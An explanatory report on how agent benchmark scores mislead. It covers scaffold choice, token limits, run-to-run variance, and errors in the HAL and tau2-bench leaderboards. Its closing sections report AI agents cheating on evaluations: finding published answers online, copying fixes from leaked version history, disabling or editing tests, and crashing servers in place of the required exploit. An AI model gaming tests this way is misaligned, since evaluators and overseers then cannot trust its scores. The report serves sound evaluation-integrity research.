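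A model may also perform better in its developer's scaffold than in a generic one. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, includes a small comparison. Kimi-K2.6 scored 16.7% in Kimi Code and 3.7% in Terminus 2, while Qwen3.7-Max scored 13.3% in Qwen Coder and 0% in Terminus 2. Kimi made more tool calls in Terminus 2 than in Kimi Code, so a lack of tool calls doesn't explain its lower score there.

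Stronger models may depend less on the scaffold, but the evidence is mixed. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), which tests long programming projects, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.3% in the Terminus 2 scaffold and 32.2% in OpenHands, while weaker models' scores changed by 3 to 10 points. Most models did better in OpenHands, but GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Plus did better in Terminus 2. On *ProductWebBench* (2026), a test of changes to websites, switching scaffolds changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by about 8 points and another leading model's by 10.5.

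An average can also hide a scaffold's effect. OpenHands and OpenCode had the same overall pass rates in Vats and Golev's study, but on tasks that involved writing a new program, OpenHands solved 69% and OpenCode 38%, with only 16 trials for each. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives a more striking example from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Each scaffold made different tasks solvable, so someone who picked the best scaffold for each task in hindsight would have solved every task with either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

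The choice of scaffold can affect which model appears to be best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely rankings of the same models agree across scaffolds, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on the hard version of CORE-Bench but only 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. Both estimates are uncertain. The lower one could plausibly be as high as 0.577, but even then the scaffold would change many rankings.

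The smallest-sounding scaffold effect comes from a different kind of statistic. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 143 leaderboard runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with a model that includes the terms

log(p / (1 − p)) = m + s + d − b

where p is the probability that an agent solves a task, m is the ability of its language model, s is the scaffold's contribution, d is an adjustment for that particular pairing, and b is the task's difficulty. Differences between language models accounted for 88% of the variation in ability, scaffolds for 8% and pairings for 4%.

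Scaffolds can make a substantial difference even with a share of only 8%. The leaderboard includes both weak and very strong models, and the wider that range is, the smaller the scaffolds' share becomes. On Bulut's estimates, replacing an average scaffold with one that is one standard deviation better raises a 50% chance of solving a task to about 61%. Teams also choose their models and scaffolds together, so the worst pairings rarely reach a leaderboard.

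The same analysis of SWE-bench Verified first attributed 38% of the variation in scores to scaffolds. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so there was little evidence for separating the model's effect from the scaffold's. Among the runs where models and scaffolds overlapped, scaffolds accounted for 14% of the variation, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%.

Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Goose's figures work out to only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, which seems too few for a model that must reread its instructions and earlier work at every turn. Goose's count probably leaves out most of that rereading. Vats and Golev list differences in how the tools count tokens among the likely causes, so the real difference in token use may be much smaller.

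### How many tokens an agent may use

Most evaluators also limit an agent's tokens, either directly or by capping its time or number of turns. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested how much these limits matter. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, allowing 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, and also used results from the institute's cybersecurity tests.

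Published Terminal-Bench evaluations typically stop at an estimated 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens. Raising the limit from 7.3 million to 10 million added an average of 1.3 points, and on SWE-bench Pro, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3. AISI's summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. These results are compatible because most of the gain comes below the largest limits already in use, so evaluators who choose a limit near the bottom of the usual range miss much of it.

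The gain of 1.3 points is also larger than it looks, because 10 million tokens is only about 37% more than 7.3 million. If scores kept rising by the same amount for each proportional increase in tokens, a tenfold increase would add about nine points. The same calculation for SWE-bench Pro gives about one point. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench when they reached the limit.

These scores aren't comparable with leaderboard scores because agents could submit up to 999 answers and received credit if any of them was correct. This applied even in runs where agents weren't told whether their answers were correct. Repeated submissions alone added 10.4 points on Terminal-Bench and 14.4 on SWE-bench Pro. A user who can't tell which answer is correct would not get that benefit.

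Token limits had a much larger effect on the institute's cybersecurity tests. Its researchers estimated time horizons as METR did, but for an 80% chance of success instead of 50%. The estimate for the leading models rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A government that relied on the lower limit would underestimate what models can do and how quickly they are improving.

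UK AISI keeps the lower limit in some of its work because the newest models would otherwise solve too many of the tasks for anyone to calculate their time horizons, and because a fixed limit allows comparisons between models. This is sensible for tracking a trend, as long as nobody treats the result as the most a model can do. The institute now tests leading models at several limits.

### Variation between identical runs

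Scores vary even when the set-up stays the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran every combination ten times, which produced 60,000 transcripts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

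Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation, though in theory it makes a model give the same output every time. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the way a server groups requests can still change a word. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, after which the agents read different files, saw different results and tried different solutions.

Two runs of the same agent will usually differ by less than the best and worst of ten runs. The standard deviation, which measures how far a run typically falls from the average, was usually between 1 and 2 points. If it is 1.5, two runs will differ by more than two points about a third of the time. So if a developer runs each version of an agent once and reports a two-point improvement, the difference may be due to chance.

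The largest gaps between scaffolds are too large to be due to chance. In the same study, the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in a minimal scaffold called nano-agent and 34.9% in another called R2E-Gym. Repeated runs in either scaffold stayed within a few points of each other. Bjarnason and colleagues wrote nano-agent themselves, so Devstral-2's developers could not have trained the model on it.

An agent's overall score can also stay steady across runs while the tasks it solves change. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper that introduced an early coding scaffold, reports six runs of it with GPT-4 on the Lite version of SWE-bench. The scores ranged only from 17.3% to 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. Bjarnason and colleagues found similar variation for DeepSWE, a model trained for coding, which solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt in R2E-Gym. They estimated that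 it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The last figure is the most relevant to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

### Is a five-point lead real?

Suppose agent A scores 67% and agent B scores 62% on a benchmark of 89 tasks, with five trials per task. Each agent has made 445 attempts. The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, which is roughly how far a score tends to fall from the value it would approach with unlimited data. For a pass rate p and n independent results, it is

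SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If all 445 trials count as independent, B's standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 445), or 2.3 points. If only the 89 tasks count as independent, it is 5.1 points. A's standard errors are almost the same.

Whether 2.3 or 5.1 is right depends partly on how similar the results of the five trials on each task are. If every task were equally hard for B, each trial would add new evidence and 2.3 would be right. If B always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the last four trials on a task would only repeat the first, and 5.1 would be right. Most agents fall between these extremes, so 2.3 and 5.1 are the limits for estimating how B would do on other tasks of the same kind.

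There is less uncertainty about whether B would get the same score again on the same 89 tasks. The standard error for that question is at most 2.3, and it would be zero if B solved exactly the same tasks every time.

The Inspect Evals maintainers separate the variation within tasks from the variation between them. The total variance here is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.236. Suppose 0.08 comes from B's inconsistency on individual tasks and 0.156 from differences in difficulty between tasks. The standard error for a rerun on the same tasks is then √(0.08 / 445), or 1.3 points. For a new set of tasks it is √(0.156 / 89 + 0.08 / 445), or 4.4 points. Running more trials reduces only the part that comes from inconsistency, so reducing the rest takes more tasks.

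To judge A's lead, a reader needs the uncertainty of the difference between the two scores. If the scores were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.2² + 2.3²), or 3.2 points, even with the smaller figures. A's lead could then plausibly be anything from −1 to 11 points. With the larger figures, the range would be −9 to 19 points.

But A and B attempted the same tasks, and a hard task tends to lower both scores. Subtracting B's score from A's on each task removes most of the effect of this shared difficulty. Suppose A solves two more of its five trials than B on 20 tasks, B solves two more than A on nine tasks, and they tie on the other 60. A's lead is 22 trials out of 445, or 4.9 points. The standard deviation of the 89 differences is about 22 points, and dividing it by √89 gives a standard error of 2.4 points. A's lead is now plausibly between 0.3 and 9.6 points, so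 it is probably real but may be tiny.

Vats and Golev compared their scaffolds task by task and found a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points for the 8-point gap between OpenCode and Goose. If they had treated the scores as unrelated, the interval would have run from about −11 to 27. Comparing task by task narrows the interval less when two agents are good at different tasks, as can happen when they use different scaffolds.

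Readers can make this comparison only if a leaderboard publishes results for individual tasks. Most people see at best a margin of error for each agent. Snorkel AI lists a top ten for Terminal-Bench 2.0 that runs from 77.3% to 84.7%, with margins of two to three points. It describes the order as real, but the first two entries are 0.2 points apart, too close to support that claim. The leader's margin of 2.1 points is also narrower than the 3.3 points that 445 independent trials would give, so it probably reflects how much the score would vary if the agent repeated the same tasks. Readers who want to know how the agent would do on other tasks should allow for more uncertainty.

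Margins of this kind don't cover differences in hardware, because those differences don't average out over more trials. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below three points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

### Release gates and training

A benchmark's tasks, environments and graders can also serve as a release gate, a test that a new version of a product must pass before its developer ships it. The scaffold and hardware should then match the product's. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing a model in several scaffolds to learn about the model, but treats the scaffold as part of what is measured when evaluating a deployed system. Similarly, a crash from lack of memory is a nuisance on a leaderboard, but a release gate should catch it if customers' machines have the same memory limit.

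A gate also turns a score into a pass or fail, so chance matters more. Suppose a company requires 65% on the 89-task benchmark, and its agent would average 63% over many runs. With a standard error of 2.3 points, the agent passes a single run about one time in five. If the team allows up to five attempts, the chance of passing at least once is about 65%. The company should fix the number of runs in advance and count all of them. It would learn more by comparing the new version of the agent with the old one task by task.

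Flaws in a benchmark have different effects when developers use its tasks and grader for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, the grader rewards some attempts, and developers adjust the model to make those attempts more likely. A loophole that would inflate one test score can therefore train a habit of exploiting loopholes, and a test that accepts only one function name rewards guessing that name. Training on a benchmark's tasks also contaminates it, so developers need to reserve other tasks for testing.

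Several projects encourage people to use the same benchmark package for both testing and training. One is CUBE, a proposed standard for connecting benchmarks to the software that runs them. The AI Alliance, which hosts its code, calls benchmarks a "gold mine of evaluation and training data". *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) lists the information that the standard's public register would hold about each benchmark, including its licence, hardware needs and number of tasks. The list has no entry for whether the tasks are reserved for testing.

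CUBE also lets benchmark designers attach correct answers or the grader's code to a task. This information can help a judging model work out why an agent failed. Lacoste and colleagues suggest also using it in training, so that a better-informed model can guide a weaker one. During a test, the harness has to keep this information from the agent, or the result is worthless.

### One scaffold for every model

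The simplest remedy for scaffold effects is to use the same scaffold for every model, as SWE-bench does on its "Bash Only" leaderboard. For 25 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Bulut found a correlation of 0.95 between their ability in Terminus 2 and their ability estimated using only other scaffolds. A fixed scaffold therefore ranks most models in roughly the same order as other scaffolds would.

A shared scaffold can still give a badly misleading result for a particular model. A reader who saw only the Terminus 2 result in *SWE-Test* would conclude that Qwen3.7-Max couldn't do the work at all. A simple scaffold may also need more time, as it did with GPT-5.4 mini, so a short time limit can undo the fairness a shared scaffold was meant to provide.

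Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* leaderboard shows only each model's score with its best-performing scaffold. The score therefore comes closer to what the model can achieve. But this favours models that many teams have entered, since the best of ten results will usually beat the best of two even if the models are equally good.

Running every model in both a shared scaffold and its developer's own would avoid the worst of both problems but roughly double the cost. For a benchmark that informs public decisions, the second run is worth paying for, at least for the leading models.

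Even when agents share a scaffold, maintainers have to set time and resource limits separately. Even with the eight-hour limit in Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or hit the cap on output length. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The Terminal-Bench team had not switched on a setting that allows longer outputs, so Sonnet 5's score may partly reflect that choice.

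### Common interfaces and judging agents

CUBE is a common interface for connecting benchmarks to platforms. At present, running ten benchmarks on five platforms can require 50 separate pieces of connecting code. With a common interface, each benchmark and each platform needs only one, for a total of 15. CUBE combines the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of giving models tools, with commands for starting, resetting and grading a task.

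Each CUBE package must also include a few sample tasks and a scripted agent that solves them. Anyone who installs the benchmark can run this agent to confirm that it gets full marks, without paying for a language model. Other tests check that tasks running at the same time don't interfere with each other. These checks would catch many broken installations before they affected a score.

The CUBE standard would not make scores comparable, because the people running a benchmark still choose the machines and can replace its default tools. Two teams could follow the standard exactly and still get scores 6 points apart, the gap that Anthropic found. The register's hardware entry also has only one figure for memory, while Anthropic recommends specifying both a guaranteed amount and a ceiling.

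Platforms also have little reason to support the standard until many benchmarks use it, and benchmark designers have little reason to convert their benchmarks until platforms support it. Lacoste and colleagues had converted nine benchmarks by March 2026, and the AI Alliance later counted ten out of the 307 it says exist.

*AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) proposes packaging each benchmark as a judge agent, which hands out the tasks and grades the results. The agent under test communicates with the judge through a standard protocol, so its developers can enter many benchmarks without writing new code for each. In a five-month competition, participants built 298 judge agents and 467 agents for them to test. Liu and colleagues also report that the system's results on coding benchmarks agreed with published ones.

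This lets developers enter a finished agent with its own scaffold, which suits a buyer who wants to compare products. It doesn't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's or give every agent the same hardware. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) uses the same approach. It presents the main benefit as less work to connect agents to benchmarks, and notes that ordinary benchmarks can also handle problems such as timeouts.

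Judge agents also add software that needs checking. In the second phase of the competition, participants competed on a selection of the top judge agents from the first phase, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). Selection was necessary because each of the 298 judge agents had its own grading logic, and a mistake in any of them would affect every agent it judged.

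## HAL and tau2-bench: errors in the software behind two public leaderboards

Errors in a benchmark's software can change an agent's score after the agent has finished its work. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026), Yangze Liu of Shandong University in China reports four such errors in two public leaderboards, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and tau2-bench. Liu found them in the leaderboards' published files without running an agent. One error accounts for a 13-point gap between two scaffolds.

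### What HAL does

Researchers at Princeton University lead HAL, which runs other people's benchmarks in one evaluation harness. They chose nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Earlier evaluators had tested four or more of HAL's models in the same scaffold on only two of these benchmarks, so earlier results were hard to compare.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 trials of nine models, which cost about $40,000. HAL's harness spread the trials over hundreds of virtual machines, so a benchmark took hours instead of weeks. The team published all the transcripts in encrypted form to keep automated scrapers from collecting them, but HAL's website offers a script that decrypts them.

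HAL lists the cost of each run next to its accuracy, so readers can see which agents are the most accurate for a given budget. The most expensive run was in that group on only one of the nine benchmarks. When models were asked to reason for longer, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues also built a general-purpose scaffold, Generalist, and compared it with scaffolds written for particular benchmarks. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

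The team used language models to search the transcripts for behaviour that pass rates don't show, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. The search also revealed that the official Few Shot scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, gave models worked examples that included tasks from the test itself. HAL removed that scaffold's results in December 2025, according to the change log on Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* page.

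Kapoor and colleagues planned to maintain and improve Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) for two years. Its website now reports a total of 26,597 trials, but the team has paused adding new models and is working on measuring agents' reliability instead. The team archived HAL's code repository in July 2026, but the scores remain online.

### What tau2-bench measures

Tau2-bench (also written τ²-bench) tests customer-service agents. Sierra, a company that builds such agents for businesses, maintains it. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a company policy while looking up and changing records in a database. The original TAU-bench had retail and airline tasks, and HAL uses the 50 airline tasks.

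*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer can also act, for example by switching off airplane mode on a mock phone. The agent has to talk the customer through the repair, and the grader checks whether the phone works at the end. Models scored about 20 points lower when guiding a customer than in a separate "no-user" mode, where the agent controls the phone itself. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made some error in 16% of telecom conversations and a critical error in 6%, compared with 40% and 12% in TAU-bench's retail tasks.

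The software has changed several times since. In March 2026 Sierra released version 1.0.0 under the name τ³-Bench, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. The release added banking tasks and voice conversations, and corrected older tasks. Many of the corrections came from outside Sierra, including from an audit by Amazon and code changes by Anthropic, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement.

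### Conversations that never reached the grader

TAU-bench's grader runs only when a conversation formally ends, either because the agent transfers the customer to a human or because the simulated customer replies with a stop signal.

HAL tested models on the airline tasks with two scaffolds, Generalist and Tool-Calling, the second of which was written for the benchmark. Generalist works through the task, sends the customer one closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't reply with the stop signal that triggers the grader, so the harness records the conversation as a failure. Liu found that the grader had run on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of Generalist's.

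Suppose an agent has 100 conversations, the grader runs on 50 of them, and 35 pass. The leaderboard shows 35%. If 30 of the other 50 would also have passed, the true pass rate is 65%. In general,

true pass rate = g × p + (1 − g) × q

where g is the share of conversations the grader checked, p is the pass rate among those, and q is the pass rate the others would have had. The leaderboard shows only g × p, which here is 0.5 × 0.7. That is the same as assuming that q is zero.

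Liu's first proposed check is to print the graded share next to every score. In the example, readers would know the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 85%, but they still couldn't assume that the ungraded conversations went as well as the graded ones. Generalist's published score was 30% with about half its conversations graded, so it passed roughly 59% of the graded ones. After Liu graded the rest, its score was 43%.

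To get that figure, Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in a copy of the airline's database and applied TAU-bench's own rule. The comparison covers the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. Across the nine models that HAL ran in both scaffolds, Generalist had trailed by 13 points, but the two scaffolds tied once Liu graded every conversation. The table gives Liu's results for each model.

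| Model | Tool-Calling, all graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |

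Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, but by three points or less for five of those seven. Its leads with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash balance its larger losses with o3 and DeepSeek R1. Each Generalist figure is based on only 40 to 82 conversations, so the small gaps could easily be due to chance.

Most of the 13-point gain comes from tasks that require the agent to read the database but not change it. TAU-bench passes the agent on these tasks whenever the database ends up unchanged, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. Terminal-Bench's reviewers would reject a task like that. Regrading makes the comparison fairer by putting both scaffolds under the same lenient rule, but it doesn't show that Generalist helped the customer. Tasks that require a change to the database provide better evidence. On those, Generalist's score rose from 28% to 33%, and the agent had made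 the required change in all 23 newly passing conversations.

The benchmark's faulty tasks also affect the corrected scores. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page acknowledges problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, such as wrong answers and contradictory policies, and offers a version with the other 26. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by members of the HAL team and other researchers, measured how often leading agents solve an airline task in all five attempts. It found that the benchmark had understated this rate by nearly 50% because of faulty and ambiguous tasks.

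After the audit, the airline results no longer support the claim that a general-purpose scaffold lowers accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues had better evidence for this claim from CORE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, which Liu's regrading doesn't affect. But HAL's later results weaken the CORE-Bench evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench in Claude Code, a general coding tool, than in the scaffold written for the benchmark. In Claude Code, it scored 77.8% with the automatic grader and 95.5% after the HAL team graded its answers by hand, and the team declared CORE-Bench solved.

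### Costs counted twice

HAL's harness uses tracing software to record every request to a model. When a request passes through two layers of software, the tracing software records it at each layer, with the same response and token count. HAL's cost column added up all the records, so it counted some requests twice.

Liu checked 134 runs and found that the reported token count was exactly double the true number in 70 and correct in 46. For example, Princeton University lists a run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, but it cost $74.99. Either price is believable for 50 airline tasks, so readers had no reason to suspect a mistake.

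HAL's cost error varies with the scaffold and the model's provider, so it can make comparisons between agents wrong. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the listed costs are correct for all ten runs in the simplest scaffold but about double the true cost for most runs in the other two. An agent listed at $15 could therefore be cheaper than one listed at $10.

Large differences in cost remain after allowing for the error. Princeton University lists two SciCode runs with the same accuracy, one at $111.11 and the other, which used the simplest scaffold, at $1.74. Even if the first run really cost half the listed figure, it still cost about 32 times as much as the second.

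Kapoor and colleagues had removed duplicate records before analysing their transcripts, but the software that calculated costs still counted them. Liu's second check is to add up only the top-level records and print the ratio between the two totals. A ratio of exactly two would have revealed the error immediately. The other 18 runs fit neither pattern, so maintainers should look into any ratio above one.

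### Actions the agent never took

TAU-bench grades an airline conversation by carrying out the reference solution and comparing the resulting database with the one the agent left. The reference solution runs in the same software the agent used, which adds every action to a single list. HAL saved the whole list as the agent's actions, including those from the reference solution.

Liu compared the saved lists with the tool calls in the raw logs and found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 of them, the agent made no tool calls, yet the record contains the complete correct solution.

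This error doesn't change the scores on the leaderboard, but it misleads anyone who counts agents' actions or trains a model on the transcripts. To measure the effect, Liu replayed the saved actions for tasks with at least two steps. The replays reproduced the recorded score in only 70% of cases, which rose to 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need transcripts because a pass or fail can hide shortcuts and dangerous behaviour. Transcripts can reveal these only if readers can tell who took each action, so Liu's third check is to label every recorded action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's.

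Without labels, the grader's actions are hard to remove. They usually come at the end of the list, but in Generalist conversations that the agent transferred to a human, they come before the closing message. In the first analysis, Liu checked only the end of each record and so misclassified 73 graded Generalist conversations as ungraded, then published a correction in November.

### Saved results under a newer grader

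Tau2-bench has a command that applies a new grader to saved conversations. Terminal-Bench also regrades saved work, and its version numbers show when regrading is enough to keep old results comparable. But tau2-bench has to rebuild the environment and replay the conversation's actions in it, and this replay can go wrong. Liu regraded public files with four versions of the software and found three kinds of change.

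On the banking tasks, a correct and well-publicised repair still changed the ranking. According to the notes for version 1.0.1, the new scores were not comparable with the old ones. The new grader reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among the 17 entries, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

Version 1.0.0 changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The release notes listed the corrections but didn't warn that they affected comparisons. When Liu regraded 800 older conversations, 77 results changed, some to a pass and others to a fail. Changes in the models' scores ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places.

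On the telecom tasks, the regrading command itself was faulty. It recognised no-user conversations by looking for one agent name, but four files used a slightly different name. For these files, the command built an environment without the customer's tools, so every attempt to use the mock phone failed. The command printed a warning for each failed call but raised no error and still reported a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one from 99% to 17%. A similar file with the expected agent name kept its original score, which shows that the name check caused the drop.

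Liu's fourth check is to state the grader and task versions with every score, and to publish a task-by-task comparison whenever maintainers regrade saved results. The comparison would have shown readers of the airline scores which results had changed. Liu also wants the regrading command to stop if too many replayed actions return something different from the original conversation. This would have caught the telecom fault before it produced a score.

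Sierra had already published leaderboards from before and after the banking change. In version 2.0.0, it put older results on a separate tab and warned against comparing them with new ones.

### What the maintainers changed

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three. By then the leaderboard had notices, dated 5 October, saying that HAL had counted some costs twice, that Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound, and that people who use the transcripts should remove the grader's actions.

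The team fully confirmed the errors within five weeks, which is a good response, especially for a project whose code it had already archived. But as of 3 November it had not corrected the costs, the scores or the transcripts. It could correct the costs from the saved logs without running any agents, so leaving them uncorrected is hard to justify.

The accuracy scores are harder to correct. Liu's method leaves out the simulated customer and checks only the database and certain required information. On Generalist conversations that already had a grade, it matched that grade 84% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the original grader had passed the conversation and Liu's method failed it, so 43% is probably too low. Marking the published scores as a lower bound is reasonable, though HAL could also show Liu's estimate next to them.

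Warnings on a web page won't reach people who have already downloaded the transcripts or copied a score into a paper. Liu suggests that the dataset include a machine-readable file listing the known errors, the records they affect and how to correct them.

By 3 November, Sierra had not replied to Liu's reports about TAU-bench and tau2-bench. Someone outside the company had written a fix for the faulty name check, but Sierra had not yet adopted it.

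### What the open logs made possible

Liu could find these errors because HAL and Sierra publish far more than scores. Liu used the raw logs to see which conversations the grader had checked and which requests HAL had counted twice. Liu also released the audit scripts, so others can check the audit's totals, which they can't do for OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench.

HAL's logs had been public for about eleven months when Liu reported the errors. The HAL team had studied the transcripts and found the Few Shot leak, but missed these errors. Rerunning HAL's published code would have produced the same wrong results. Finding the errors required recalculating the scores and costs from the raw logs, and the leaderboards depended on a volunteer to do that.

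Liu expects similar errors elsewhere because many agent benchmarks wait for a conversation to end before grading it, or replay actions in the agent's environment. That is a sensible reason to check other benchmarks, but two leaderboards are too few to estimate how common the errors are. Finding these errors also doesn't show that HAL and tau2-bench are less reliable than leaderboards with private logs, where an outsider could not have done this audit.

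## Transcript reviews that found cheating on public leaderboards

A grader can work as intended and still pass an agent that copied the answer. The copying is often visible in the transcript but not in the pass rate. People who reviewed transcripts found agents taking shortcuts and companies giving their own agents an unfair advantage.

### Whether the agent or its developer cheated

Terminal-Bench distinguishes reward hacking from cheating in the rules it announced in 2026 for its version 2.0 leaderboard. Reward hacking is when a model exploits a loophole to solve a task without showing the ability the task was meant to measure, most often by finding the solution on the internet. Cheating is when the submitter alters the benchmark in the agent's favour or gives the agent information about particular tasks.

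The remedy depends on how many results the cheating could have affected. Suppose an agent passes 356 of 445 trials, but in four of those passes it found the answer online. The maintainers can score those four as zero, which lowers the pass rate from 80.0% to 79.1%, and still count the other 352. But if the company had given its agent the hidden tests, any of the 356 passes might depend on them and nobody could tell which, so Terminal-Bench takes down the whole submission in such cases.

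Other evaluators use "cheating" for both. Hamin and Edelman wrote *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* for CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models. They define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the task works, which Terminal-Bench would call reward hacking. A report of "cheating" on a benchmark may therefore concern only the model's behavior, not the conduct of the company that entered the agent.

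It is debatable whether some of these shortcuts count as cheating. One Hacker News commenter thought it would be smart to reuse an existing fix, and many programmers would agree. CAISI avoids the question of blame. NIST's *Background*, the first part of its series on the subject, counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, even if the model broke no written rule. That is the right test for a benchmark, because a score on old bugs is supposed to predict how an agent will handle new ones, which have no fix to look up.

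### CAISI's search of its own records

CAISI had too many old transcripts for its staff to read, so it built a search tool on the Inspect framework. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that three language models read each transcript, along with the task's intended solution, the original grade, and a list of known kinds of cheating with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases that averaged at least 5. People then checked every reported case in which cheating had led to a pass.

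Successful cheating was rare on two of the three benchmarks. On Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 found a published answer online three times and OpenAI's o3 did so once. These four cases made up 0.3% of the transcripts. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks without properly fixing the bug, in one case by disabling the check that the bug had triggered.

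The third benchmark was CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, in which an agent has to exploit a particular known vulnerability in a server. In 4.8% of transcripts, the agent achieved the required effect some other way, such as by overloading the server until it stopped responding. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did this, often on the same tasks, so those tasks needed repair.

The SWE-bench percentages understate the cheating for anyone comparing models, because they pool the transcripts of all five models. CAISI ran each model once on 498 tasks, so o4-mini's five cases are 0.2% of all the transcripts but 1% of its own, and they raised its score by one percentage point. CAISI also warns that its reviewers may have missed cases. The human check could remove false alarms, but it couldn't find cheating that the reviewing models had overlooked.

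Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench "flag", the secret text that proves an agent has solved the challenge, and none guessed correctly. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the harness restores the original tests before grading. The low rate of successful cheating therefore partly reflects good defences, and it might have been far higher on a benchmark without them.

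The search also exposed mistakes by CAISI. It had given agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so they could install software, and learned only from other evaluators' published transcripts that those evaluators had not given their agents access. Its Cybench instructions never told agents not to look up solutions. Its CVE-Bench instructions banned looking up "any additional information", although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that it now runs coding tests offline, limits cybersecurity tests to software installation and approved websites, and has rewritten its rules.

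### Repairs left in the project's history

A SWE-bench task should include the project's version history only from before the official fix. The SWE-bench team's code for removing later history missed some of it, so an agent that searched the history could find the fix.

After users reported this, a team member wrote on Hacker News that very few agents had used the loophole, and only in a very small share of their attempts. Another commenter objected that the team had described only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check old transcripts. Team members said they had read many transcripts without noticing the loophole because only recent models had begun to exploit it. SWE-bench publishes the logs of leaderboard entries, so outsiders could assess how much the loophole had affected past results. CAISI cites this as a reason for other evaluators to publish their logs.

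In November 2025, SWE-bench (2025) reported a broader check that compared the patches in every Verified and Lite submission with the official fixes. Excluding one outlier, an average of 6.7% of the patches submitted for Verified contained the official fix word for word, and no submission exceeded 13%. The outlier, an agent called Honeycomb, had a rate of 78.7%, but its developers had apparently uploaded the wrong file, with 2,236 patches instead of 500. Among the 500 that counted, the rate was a normal 3.2%.

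This check is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is little help in detecting use of the loophole. An agent can read the official fix and write it slightly differently. It can also match a short fix by chance, because there are few ways to correct two lines. SWE-bench plans to question submitters whose match rate exceeds 20%. An agent that copied one fix in ten, on top of the usual 6.7%, would stay under that limit.

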